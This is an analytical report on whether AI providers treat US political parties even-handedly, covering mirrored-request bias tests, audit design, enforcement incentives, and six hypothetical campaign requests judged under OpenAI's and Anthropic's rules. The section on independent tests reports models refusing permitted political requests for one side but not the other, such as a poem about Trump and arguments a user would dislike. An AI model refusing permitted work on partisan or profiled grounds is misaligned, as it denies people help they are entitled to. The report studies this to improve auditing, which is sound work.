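The table could show no American cases simply because companies investigate few American leads. Suppose a company investigates 100 foreign leads and five American ones, and one lead in ten in each group turns out to be a real operation. The company should expect to find about ten foreign operations, but it has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of finding no American ones. The table is therefore useful for learning how operations work, but not for judging whether the companies are lenient towards Americans, or towards one American party.

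### Mirrored requests

Researchers can test a model more directly than they can test a team of investigators, because they can send it the same request twice and change only the political side. They might ask for a fundraising email for a Democrat who supports the price cap, then for a Republican who opposes it, and compare the results.

Anthropic runs such a test before each model launch. In April 2026, it reported that Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. A model loses marks if, for instance, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. When Anthropic described the method in November 2025, the test had 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and another AI model graded the responses. Anthropic published the prompts so that others could repeat the test.

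Those scores are high, but they don't show which party the model treated worse when it failed. A score of 95% on 1,350 pairs would mean about 68 were uneven. The model would get that score whether it treated each party worse in 34 pairs, which would be slightly erratic, or the same party worse in all 68, which would be consistent bias. Anthropic's separate test of 600 election requests, half of them legitimate, has the same limitation, since the April post doesn't break down the results by party.

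OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from several political perspectives. It measured five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage, the model stating political opinions as its own, and refusals without a good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts pulled the models away from neutrality more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

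OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. That estimate covers all answers, and most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and spreadsheets. A campaign would care about the rate among political answers. If 1% of answers concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that up to 1% of the political ones were biased.

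Independent tests have found models refusing one side more than the other. In early 2023, ChatGPT declined to write a poem admiring Donald Trump and then wrote one about Joe Biden. A single pair of requests is weak evidence, because a model's answers vary. Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra tested refusals more systematically in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024). They gave GPT-3.5 information about the user before making a request, and it was more likely to refuse to argue for a political position the user would probably dislike. A conservative who asked for a liberal argument, perhaps to prepare for a debate, could be refused when a liberal would not be.

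GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the result doesn't describe today's ChatGPT, but it is still relevant to test design. A model could treat both parties' requests identically when it has no information about the user, yet discriminate when it has some. Auditors should therefore vary the information about the user as well as the party, particularly now that chatbots can draw on earlier conversations.

A convincing test also needs many requests. Suppose a model refuses 10% of one party's requests and 15% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the auditor needs about 680 requests per party:

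7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 683

If Anthropic's 300 legitimate requests split evenly between two parties, an auditor would have 150 per party and could reliably detect only a much larger gap, such as 10% against 22%. The requests also need to differ from each other, because sending one prompt 680 times measures only how the model handles that prompt.

The hardest part is deciding which requests are equivalent. "Explain why the cap would help families" and "Explain why the cap would hurt families" are a fair pair. But if one party's leader has a criminal conviction and the other's does not, requests for a leaflet about each leader's conviction match only in their wording. A model that writes the true leaflet and refuses the false one is correctly responding to that factual difference. People from both parties should approve the pairs before anyone sees the results, because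 afterwards each side will be tempted to reject the pairs that embarrass it.

### When the parties use different models

Even if every provider were even-handed, differences between their rules could still favour one party. In May 2026, four newsletter authors and consultants surveyed 68 American campaign professionals. One of the four, Katie Harbath, reports in her newsletter, Anchor Change, how many respondents used each model.

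| Model | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82% | 58% |
| ChatGPT | 43% | 74% |

Of the 18 survey respondents who used Grok, xAI's model, 14 were Republicans and one was a Democrat. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* describes the figure for Claude as the share of Democrats who call it their "model of choice". The Democrats' figures add up to 125%, so the phrase can't mean a single favourite for both models. Anchor Change's wording, that people "use" these models, makes more sense.

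The survey is too small to establish the size of the gap. Its percentages are consistent with a sample of 28 Democrats and 31 Republicans. With samples that small, the 24-point difference in Claude use has a margin of error of about 22 points, and the 31-point difference in ChatGPT use has a margin of about 24 points. The respondents also weren't a random sample of the profession. A real difference between the parties seems likely, but it could be much smaller than the reported gaps.

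OpenAI bans mass campaign emails and Anthropic allows them, so if the pattern is real, OpenAI's ban affects Republicans more than Democrats. In the survey, 42% of the Republicans didn't use Claude, compared with 18% of the Democrats. This difference could arise without anyone at OpenAI intending it, and testing with mirrored requests wouldn't detect it, because ChatGPT could refuse both parties' emails equally often.

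The practical effect may be modest. Grok's published rules don't ban campaigning, and about 45% of the Republicans used it. A campaign can also switch models in an afternoon. The imbalance could be reversed on other subjects. For example, Anthropic's ban on false political information is broader than OpenAI's, and more of the Democrats would encounter it.

The parties may choose different models partly because of the companies' politics. Harbath suggested to Campaigns & Elections that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might have put Republicans off Claude. If each party comes to rely on the provider it considers friendly, each provider will mostly police one side, and its enforcement totals will look lopsided even if its reviewers treat both sides alike.

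### Providers' own interests

OpenAI needs many data centres, so it had a stake in its report on the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) pointed out that the report echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. In the report, OpenAI called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and compared the false claims about itself to earlier Chinese campaigns against Western rare-earth companies.

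Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaigns didn't appear to have been effective, and the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) said they had achieved "basically nothing".

OpenAI answers part of this criticism in the report by saying it publishes such findings to help others recognise similar attempts. That is a good reason, but we don't know whether OpenAI would have published its findings about an equally small network that praised data centres. Someone outside the company would have to see the cases it decided not to publish to find out.

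The companies and their leaders also spend money on politics. Federal filings show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Greg Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation and supports candidates from both parties. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who want more AI safeguards. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help elect Trump.

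None of this shows that anyone asked a reviewer to spare a friendly campaign. These donations don't all favour the same party, and the two groups focused on AI divide candidates by their views on regulation. An auditor could therefore compare how a provider treats campaigns for and against AI regulation, which a comparison by party would miss. The provider's own interest is much clearer there than in a dispute between Republicans and Democrats.

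US officials have put pressure on providers over alleged bias. In July 2025, Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" told agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" on social media, and some scientists responded by citing the study of Twitter suspensions (Tech Policy Press, *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship*).

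Anthropic's conflict with the government has been the most serious. In 2026, the Pentagon declared the company an "unacceptable risk" to national security after a dispute over the use of its models in classified systems. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law.

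Both companies deny political bias. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation opens by stating that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." In October 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to criticism from Trump administration officials by citing outside studies. One of them, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, had rated an earlier Claude model as less biased than most competitors. Both companies' statements concern what the models write and don't address how the companies choose which accounts to investigate.

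Government pressure could make enforcement less fair while also reducing complaints. A provider that fears the governing party can reduce its risk by overlooking that party's violations. This would leave no wrongly banned users to complain, and rechecking the bans would show that all of them were correct. A government has a legitimate interest in whether the products it buys are biased, but the party in office shouldn't be the only one measuring that bias, because it is also competing in the next election.

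### What outsiders could check

Harbath argues in Anchor Change that AI companies should disclose more about their mistakes and how they make decisions. The most useful disclosures would each reveal a different kind of bias.

| Remedy | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored requests | A model that refuses one side more often | Biased decisions about real accounts |
| Published error rates for each side | Wrongful bans, and violations that reviewers cleared | Violations that nobody flagged |
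| Outside audits with access to case files | Investigations that the company dropped or never published | Leads that the company never received |
| Publication rules set in advance | Publicity for some operations but not for similar ones | Bias in the original investigation |

Mirrored requests are the cheapest option, and anyone with an account can send them. However, a provider can train its models on a published test, so auditors should publish their method and some examples but keep most prompts private and replace them regularly.

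The public would learn more about bans from error rates, but these may be based on few cases. If a provider rechecks all 45 bans on one side and finds five mistakes, the error rate is 11%, but the reviewers' underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, so one bad month could look like a scandal. The provider should publish the counts along with the percentages, and combine several months when a side has few bans. It should also say who did the rechecking, because a company that checks its own decisions may repeat its mistakes.

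An outside audit could be the most thorough check, since the auditor could read cases that the provider closed without publicising them. Anthropic has asked three outside organisations to help review how its models handle free expression, including in political conversations: The Future of Free Speech (a think tank at Vanderbilt University), the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, and the Collective Intelligence Project. Their different outlooks should make the findings harder to dismiss as partisan. But Anthropic describes a review of the models' behaviour, so it may not cover account bans or how the company chooses what to investigate.

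Auditing bans would intrude more on users' privacy, so auditors could start with a few hundred cases, with names and account details removed. Two reviewers with different politics could judge each case independently. If they agree on nearly all the cases, the rule is probably clear enough to enforce fairly. If they often disagree along party lines, the provider should rewrite the rule before blaming the people who apply it.

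Rules on publication would take very little effort to adopt. A provider could commit to publishing a short notice about every operation above a certain size, say ten accounts, whatever its country or cause. The notice could leave out the sponsor's name and any detail that would endanger someone. For operations that criticise the provider or its industry, an outside reviewer could check the evidence and the wording first. OpenAI could have done this with the data-centre report, since the campaign had hardly any audience and a short delay would have done little harm.

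A provider that finds unequal error rates should reopen the doubtful bans, recheck the accounts it cleared, and find out where the difference arose. It can retrain a classifier that flags one party's slogans too readily or, if the difference comes from tips, look for sources that watch the other side. It shouldn't ban more people on the favoured side just to make the totals match.

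## Six borderline requests judged step by step

The six requests below are hypothetical, and all involve a dispute over capping electricity prices. For each one, a reviewer asks who would be misled and about what, how many apparent speakers there are for each real person who agreed, whether the user's identity matters, what the provider can know, and how it should respond. The likely results are interpretations of the rules in force since November 2026, and neither company has ruled on these cases.

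A reviewer should start by assuming that a political request is probably honest. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.002%, or one in 50,000, contained requests that violated the company's election rules. Even if all of these were among the 0.51% of conversations about elections or voting, only about one in 250 of those conversations would contain a violation. The figure misses any deception that doesn't show in the conversation, but it is a good reason to ask the user a question before closing an account.

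### Hypothetical 1: a campaign's 500 emails

A candidate who supports the cap asks for 500 versions of a campaign email, each for a different group of voters, such as pensioners who rent or parents in small towns. The candidate signs every version, and staff approve each one before it goes out.

The emails don't mislead anyone about who is speaking or paying, and however many versions there are, they all openly come from one person. The factual claims need more care, because the campaign might promise pensioners that taxpayers will fund the cap while promising taxpayers that it will cost them nothing. Few voters would see both emails, but the provider would, so it is unusually well placed to notice the contradiction. But it can't see how the campaign obtained its voter data.

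The candidate's identity matters only because the signature has to be genuine. Under a rule against deception, the model should write the emails and point out any conflicting promises.

OpenAI would refuse. It forbids "individualized or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews them", so the staff's approval makes no difference. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, also rules out content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". This seems to cover even honest tailoring, since one of the forbidden examples is just a letter meant to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans.

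A model may not follow its written rule. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models and found that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, scored an average of 79% for following the company's specification and lower on avoiding political manipulation.

Anthropic would probably allow the emails now. Until November 12, as Rijo notes, its policy barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", which would probably have ruled them out. The remaining obstacle is Anthropic's ban on automated messages to voters at scale "that conceal their artificial origin". The policy doesn't specify whether failing to mention AI counts as concealing it. Rijo also reports that Anthropic no longer lists automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, a category that required human review and AI disclosure. This suggests that not mentioning AI is usually acceptable, but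 a footer disclosing it would remove the doubt.

Perplexity, an AI search company, would probably refuse the emails, as OpenAI would. Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, as Bernard reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026).

Anthropic's answer would change to no if the campaign had sorted its voters using stolen health records, because its privacy rules forbid misusing health data. OpenAI's answer would change to yes if the campaign asked for one speech that the candidate would deliver. The Model Spec gives a persuasive speech for "Candidate X" as an example of a request the model should fulfil.

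### Hypothetical 2: a union's letter-writing tool

A union with 5,000 members builds a tool on a provider's model. Members who support the cap describe their own situation to it, edit the draft it writes and send the result to their legislator.

If all 5,000 members take part, legislators receive 5,000 letters, each from a person who agreed to it. Some legislators may overestimate how much work went into each letter, or not realise that the union suggested it. A closing line such as "I wrote this with my union's AI tool" would correct both impressions. The greater risk is that the model, when asked for a moving letter, invents a personal story, such as one about a grandmother who can't pay her heating bill. The tool should ask members about their own experience and leave out the story if they don't have one.

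The union's power over the people who sign matters more than its identity. Suppose an electricity company gave its employees the same tool to oppose the cap. Each letter would still come from one real person, but some employees might fear for their jobs if they refused. A provider could ask either organisation whether taking part is voluntary and whether managers can see who did.

The provider can read the union's standing instructions to the model, so it can check whether the union has told the model to invent stories or hide the union's role. But it has to trust the union on who its members are. The best response is to allow the tool and ask how the union confirms each person's approval.

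Anthropic's rules would probably permit this. The words "conceal their artificial origin" again leave some doubt, which the closing line would remove. Anthropic would also require the tool to tell members they are dealing with AI.

OpenAI's answer depends on what counts as "lobbying", which its policy doesn't define. The Model Spec describes the ban on campaigning and lobbying as "including the generation of political messaging at scale". ChatGPT would therefore probably help one member with a letter, but OpenAI would have grounds to block the union's tool.

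The FiscalNote case doesn't settle the matter. The union's letters would count as "grassroots advocacy campaigns", the phrase in FiscalNote's amended press release, but OpenAI's current policy has no exception for grassroots work. The union could request one, since OpenAI may grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions", though the only published example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

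If only 1,500 members used the tool and the union sent 5,000 letters anyway, there would appear to be about 3.3 letter writers for each member who agreed. Both companies would forbid this, OpenAI because it is deceitful and Anthropic because it misleads legislators about "how widely a view is held".

### Hypothetical 3: an agency's fifty citizens

An advertising agency asks for 50 posts supporting the cap, each in the voice of a different ordinary citizen. It doesn't say where the posts will appear.

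If the agency publishes the messages through fake accounts, one copywriter's work will appear to come from fifty citizens. Readers will be wrong about who is speaking and how many people agree, whoever the client is.

But the provider doesn't yet know that the agency will publish anything. The posts might be sample data for testing survey software. The model should ask where the posts will appear and under whose names. If the agency says they will go on accounts it controls, the model should refuse, and an investigator should check what else the agency has produced.

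Anthropic's new enforcement wording gives it more choice in a case like this. Rijo notes that the company used to act if it learned of a violation, but can now act "if we suspect that you may have violated" the policy. It has also added warnings and limits to its penalties. Anthropic could therefore limit the agency's account while someone asks about the posts, but the same wording lets it penalise an agency that has done nothing wrong. A refusal alone shouldn't count against the customer, because Anthropic says that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation".

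Once the purpose is clear, both companies forbid the work. OpenAI bans "fake comments" and "other astroturfed activity" in campaigning, and its general ban on deceit applies even if the posts mention no candidate. Anthropic bans fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held". It also forbids users to "market, sell, or solicit funding" for such a service, so the agency could break the rule by pitching the service before publishing any posts.

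The answer changes if the agency wants the posts, labeled as invented, for a course that teaches journalists to spot astroturfing. Anthropic bans creating fake personas "in order to mislead people", which the course doesn't do. OpenAI's list includes "fake comments" without specifying their purpose, but its reference to astroturfing suggests that the term means comments passed off as real.

### Hypothetical 4: an embassy's signed article

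Three weeks before an election, the embassy of a country that exports electricity wants help with a newspaper article opposing the cap. The ambassador will sign it with their name and title. The main parties disagree about the cap, but the article mentions none of them.

Readers know who is speaking and which government the speaker works for, and the article doesn't make one person look like several. It could still mislead readers about the facts, for example by inventing a forecast of power cuts. The provider can't easily confirm that the user works at the embassy, but a newspaper editor can call and ask.

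The speaker's identity matters more here than in the other five cases, because some people object to foreign governments getting involved in elections, even openly. Under a rule against deception, the model should help, keep the ambassador's title in the byline and flag any figure it can't support.

Anthropic's rules would allow the article, though a clause on plagiarism also forbids users to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". The clause seems written for students, but it could apply to an embassy that sends an AI-written article to a newspaper that requires authors to disclose AI use. The embassy could comply by telling the editor that it used AI.

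It is unclear whether OpenAI's rules allow the article. Its policy bans "lobbying" and "foreign or domestic election interference" without defining either. Its campaign rules also cover implied support for a party if the message is "scaled", but the help page doesn't specify whether one article with a million readers counts as scaled. The Model Spec, however, allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience". ChatGPT would probably write the article, but OpenAI could cite its policy to justify a refusal.

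Suppose instead that the embassy pays a local energy professor to sign the article alone. The professor is real and agrees with every sentence, so the article still has as many real speakers as it appears to have. But readers would think an independent expert had weighed the question. Anthropic forbids this as concealed sponsorship, and OpenAI could forbid it as deceit.

If the ambassador openly added a call to vote for a particular party, Anthropic's policy would still seem to allow the article, but OpenAI would have a stronger reason to refuse it.

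### Hypothetical 5: a dissident's two accounts

A dissident in exile writes under two pseudonyms, using one account in their home country's main language and another in English. The posts are about a price cap that has left villages at home without power. The dissident asks a model to edit posts for both accounts.

Readers don't learn the author's name, but the author doesn't pose as an eyewitness or a neutral expert on either account. Anyone who follows both might see two critics where there is one, a ratio of 2. If the accounts' audiences hardly overlap, most readers see only one of them. The count should therefore cover speakers in the same conversation, not every account a person owns.

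The provider can see that one customer is writing for both accounts, but not whether that customer is a dissident or a government agent telling the same story. In either case, the model should edit the posts and advise the user not to let the accounts vouch for each other. The provider therefore doesn't need to demand proof that could endanger a real exile.

Anthropic would probably allow this, but two clauses in its policy leave room for doubt. One bans accounts that "mislead audiences" about the origin of content, and a strict reviewer might apply that to any false name. The other forbids users to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If a social media platform requires real names, using a false one is the dissident's safest choice, but it breaks the platform's rules and perhaps Anthropic's too. A reviewer would do better to leave the question of real names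 to the platform.

With OpenAI, the result may depend on how the dissident phrases the request. "Edit this post about the power cuts" should succeed, but "Help me turn voters against the government" may not, because the Model Spec's forbidden examples include a question about turning Indian voters against their government. Under that example, a whole electorate would count as a target group. In another OpenAI example, the model declines to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among young people in Britain.

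Both companies would refuse if the dissident ran 40 accounts that praised each other's posts. The ratio of accounts to people would be 40 to 1, and Anthropic's policy names "sockpuppets". Even two accounts would be too many if the second replied to the first while posing as a stranger who had seen the same power cut.

### Hypothetical 6: influencer scripts that leave out the payment

A political committee that opposes the cap is paying 20 influencers to make videos. They all agree with its position. The committee asks for 20 scripts and adds, "Don't mention that we're paying."

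The ratio is 1, but followers would be wrong about who is paying. A children's charity with the same plan should get the same answer as the committee.

The provider knows more than usual here because the user has written down the suspicious instruction. The instruction still isn't conclusive, since the committee might want a natural script and plan to use the platform's "paid partnership" label. The model should ask whether the posts will carry a clear label. If they will, it can write the scripts. Otherwise, it should offer only a version that discloses the payment. A user who drops the instruction and tries again without promising a label deserves closer review.

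Anthropic's rule directly covers this case, since it forbids users to "intentionally conceal the sponsorship of content or messaging intended to influence public opinion". If the platform requires a label for paid posts, Anthropic's clause on other platforms' terms would also apply.

OpenAI would probably refuse too, but its reason is less clear. It permits "scripts" that a person will deliver, as the influencers would here. It bans "fake endorsements", but these influencers believe what they say. OpenAI could still base a refusal on the general word "deceit", or on its campaign ban if the videos also attack a candidate.

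If the videos included the spoken line "The committee paid me to make this video", Anthropic's answer would change to yes. OpenAI's would probably change only if the videos also avoided candidates and OpenAI didn't treat them as lobbying.

The committee's name can defeat the purpose of the disclosure. In an August 2026 Techdirt article, Brian Sheppard and Andrew Moshirnia report that strategists give some US political action committees names that signal the opposite of their goals. Suppose electricity companies fund this committee and call it "Families for Lower Bills". The disclosure "Paid for by Families for Lower Bills" would be accurate but would mislead most viewers. Anthropic's ban on misrepresenting sponsorship might cover this, but the policy doesn't say whether a registered name is enough. A reviewer could ask for an addition such as "funded by electricity companies".

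### The campaign emails from the opposing party

Suppose the rival party, which opposes the cap, also asks for 500 signed emails. Its version for pensioners warns that the cap will cause power cuts this winter, while the first party's warned that pensioners would have to choose between heating and food. Both messages predict something frightening, and a reviewer who supports the cap may see the first party's as information and the rival's as scaremongering.

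Before opening the second case, the reviewer should write down the reason for the first decision without naming the party. It might read, "A named candidate makes a prediction and invents no evidence." If it also describes the rival's email, the decision should be the same. The reviewer should decide differently only if the emails differ in a way that someone else can check, such as one quoting a grid operator's report that doesn't exist.

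Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should refuse both parties, so the reviewer should also compare what it offers them instead. In the Model Spec's examples, the model declines to write the targeted message and offers to write one for a broad audience. If ChatGPT makes that offer to only one party, it has treated them differently even though it refused both.

### Results

| Hypothetical request | What people would get wrong | Apparent speakers per real one | OpenAI | Anthropic | A change that flips the answer |
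|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 500 signed campaign emails | Nothing, if the promises are consistent | 1 | No | Probably yes | OpenAI: one speech instead. Anthropic: stolen health data |
| 2. Union letter tool | Perhaps the union's role | 1 | Unclear, depends on "lobbying" | Probably yes | The union sends letters for members who never agreed |
| 3. Fifty citizens' posts | Who is speaking and how many agree | 50 | No, if published as real | No, if published as real | The posts are labelled examples for a course |
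| 4. Embassy's signed article | Nothing, if the facts are right | 1 | Unclear, perhaps yes | Yes | A paid professor signs it instead |
| 5. Dissident's two accounts | Little, if they don't vouch for each other | 1 or 2 | Probably yes, depending on the wording | Probably yes | 40 accounts that praise each other |
| 6. Scripts that hide payment | Who is paying | 1 | Probably no | No | A clear sponsor line (OpenAI may still refuse) |

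Reasonable policies differ on the campaign emails, the union's tool and the embassy's article. All three can be entirely honest, so a provider that forbids them needs a reason other than deception, such as a fear of tailored messages, a wish to stay out of lobbying, or a belief that foreign governments shouldn't take part in elections. Either rule is defensible, depending on whether one shares those concerns. Reviewers may also disagree about the dissident's accounts, mainly over how much protection a false name deserves.
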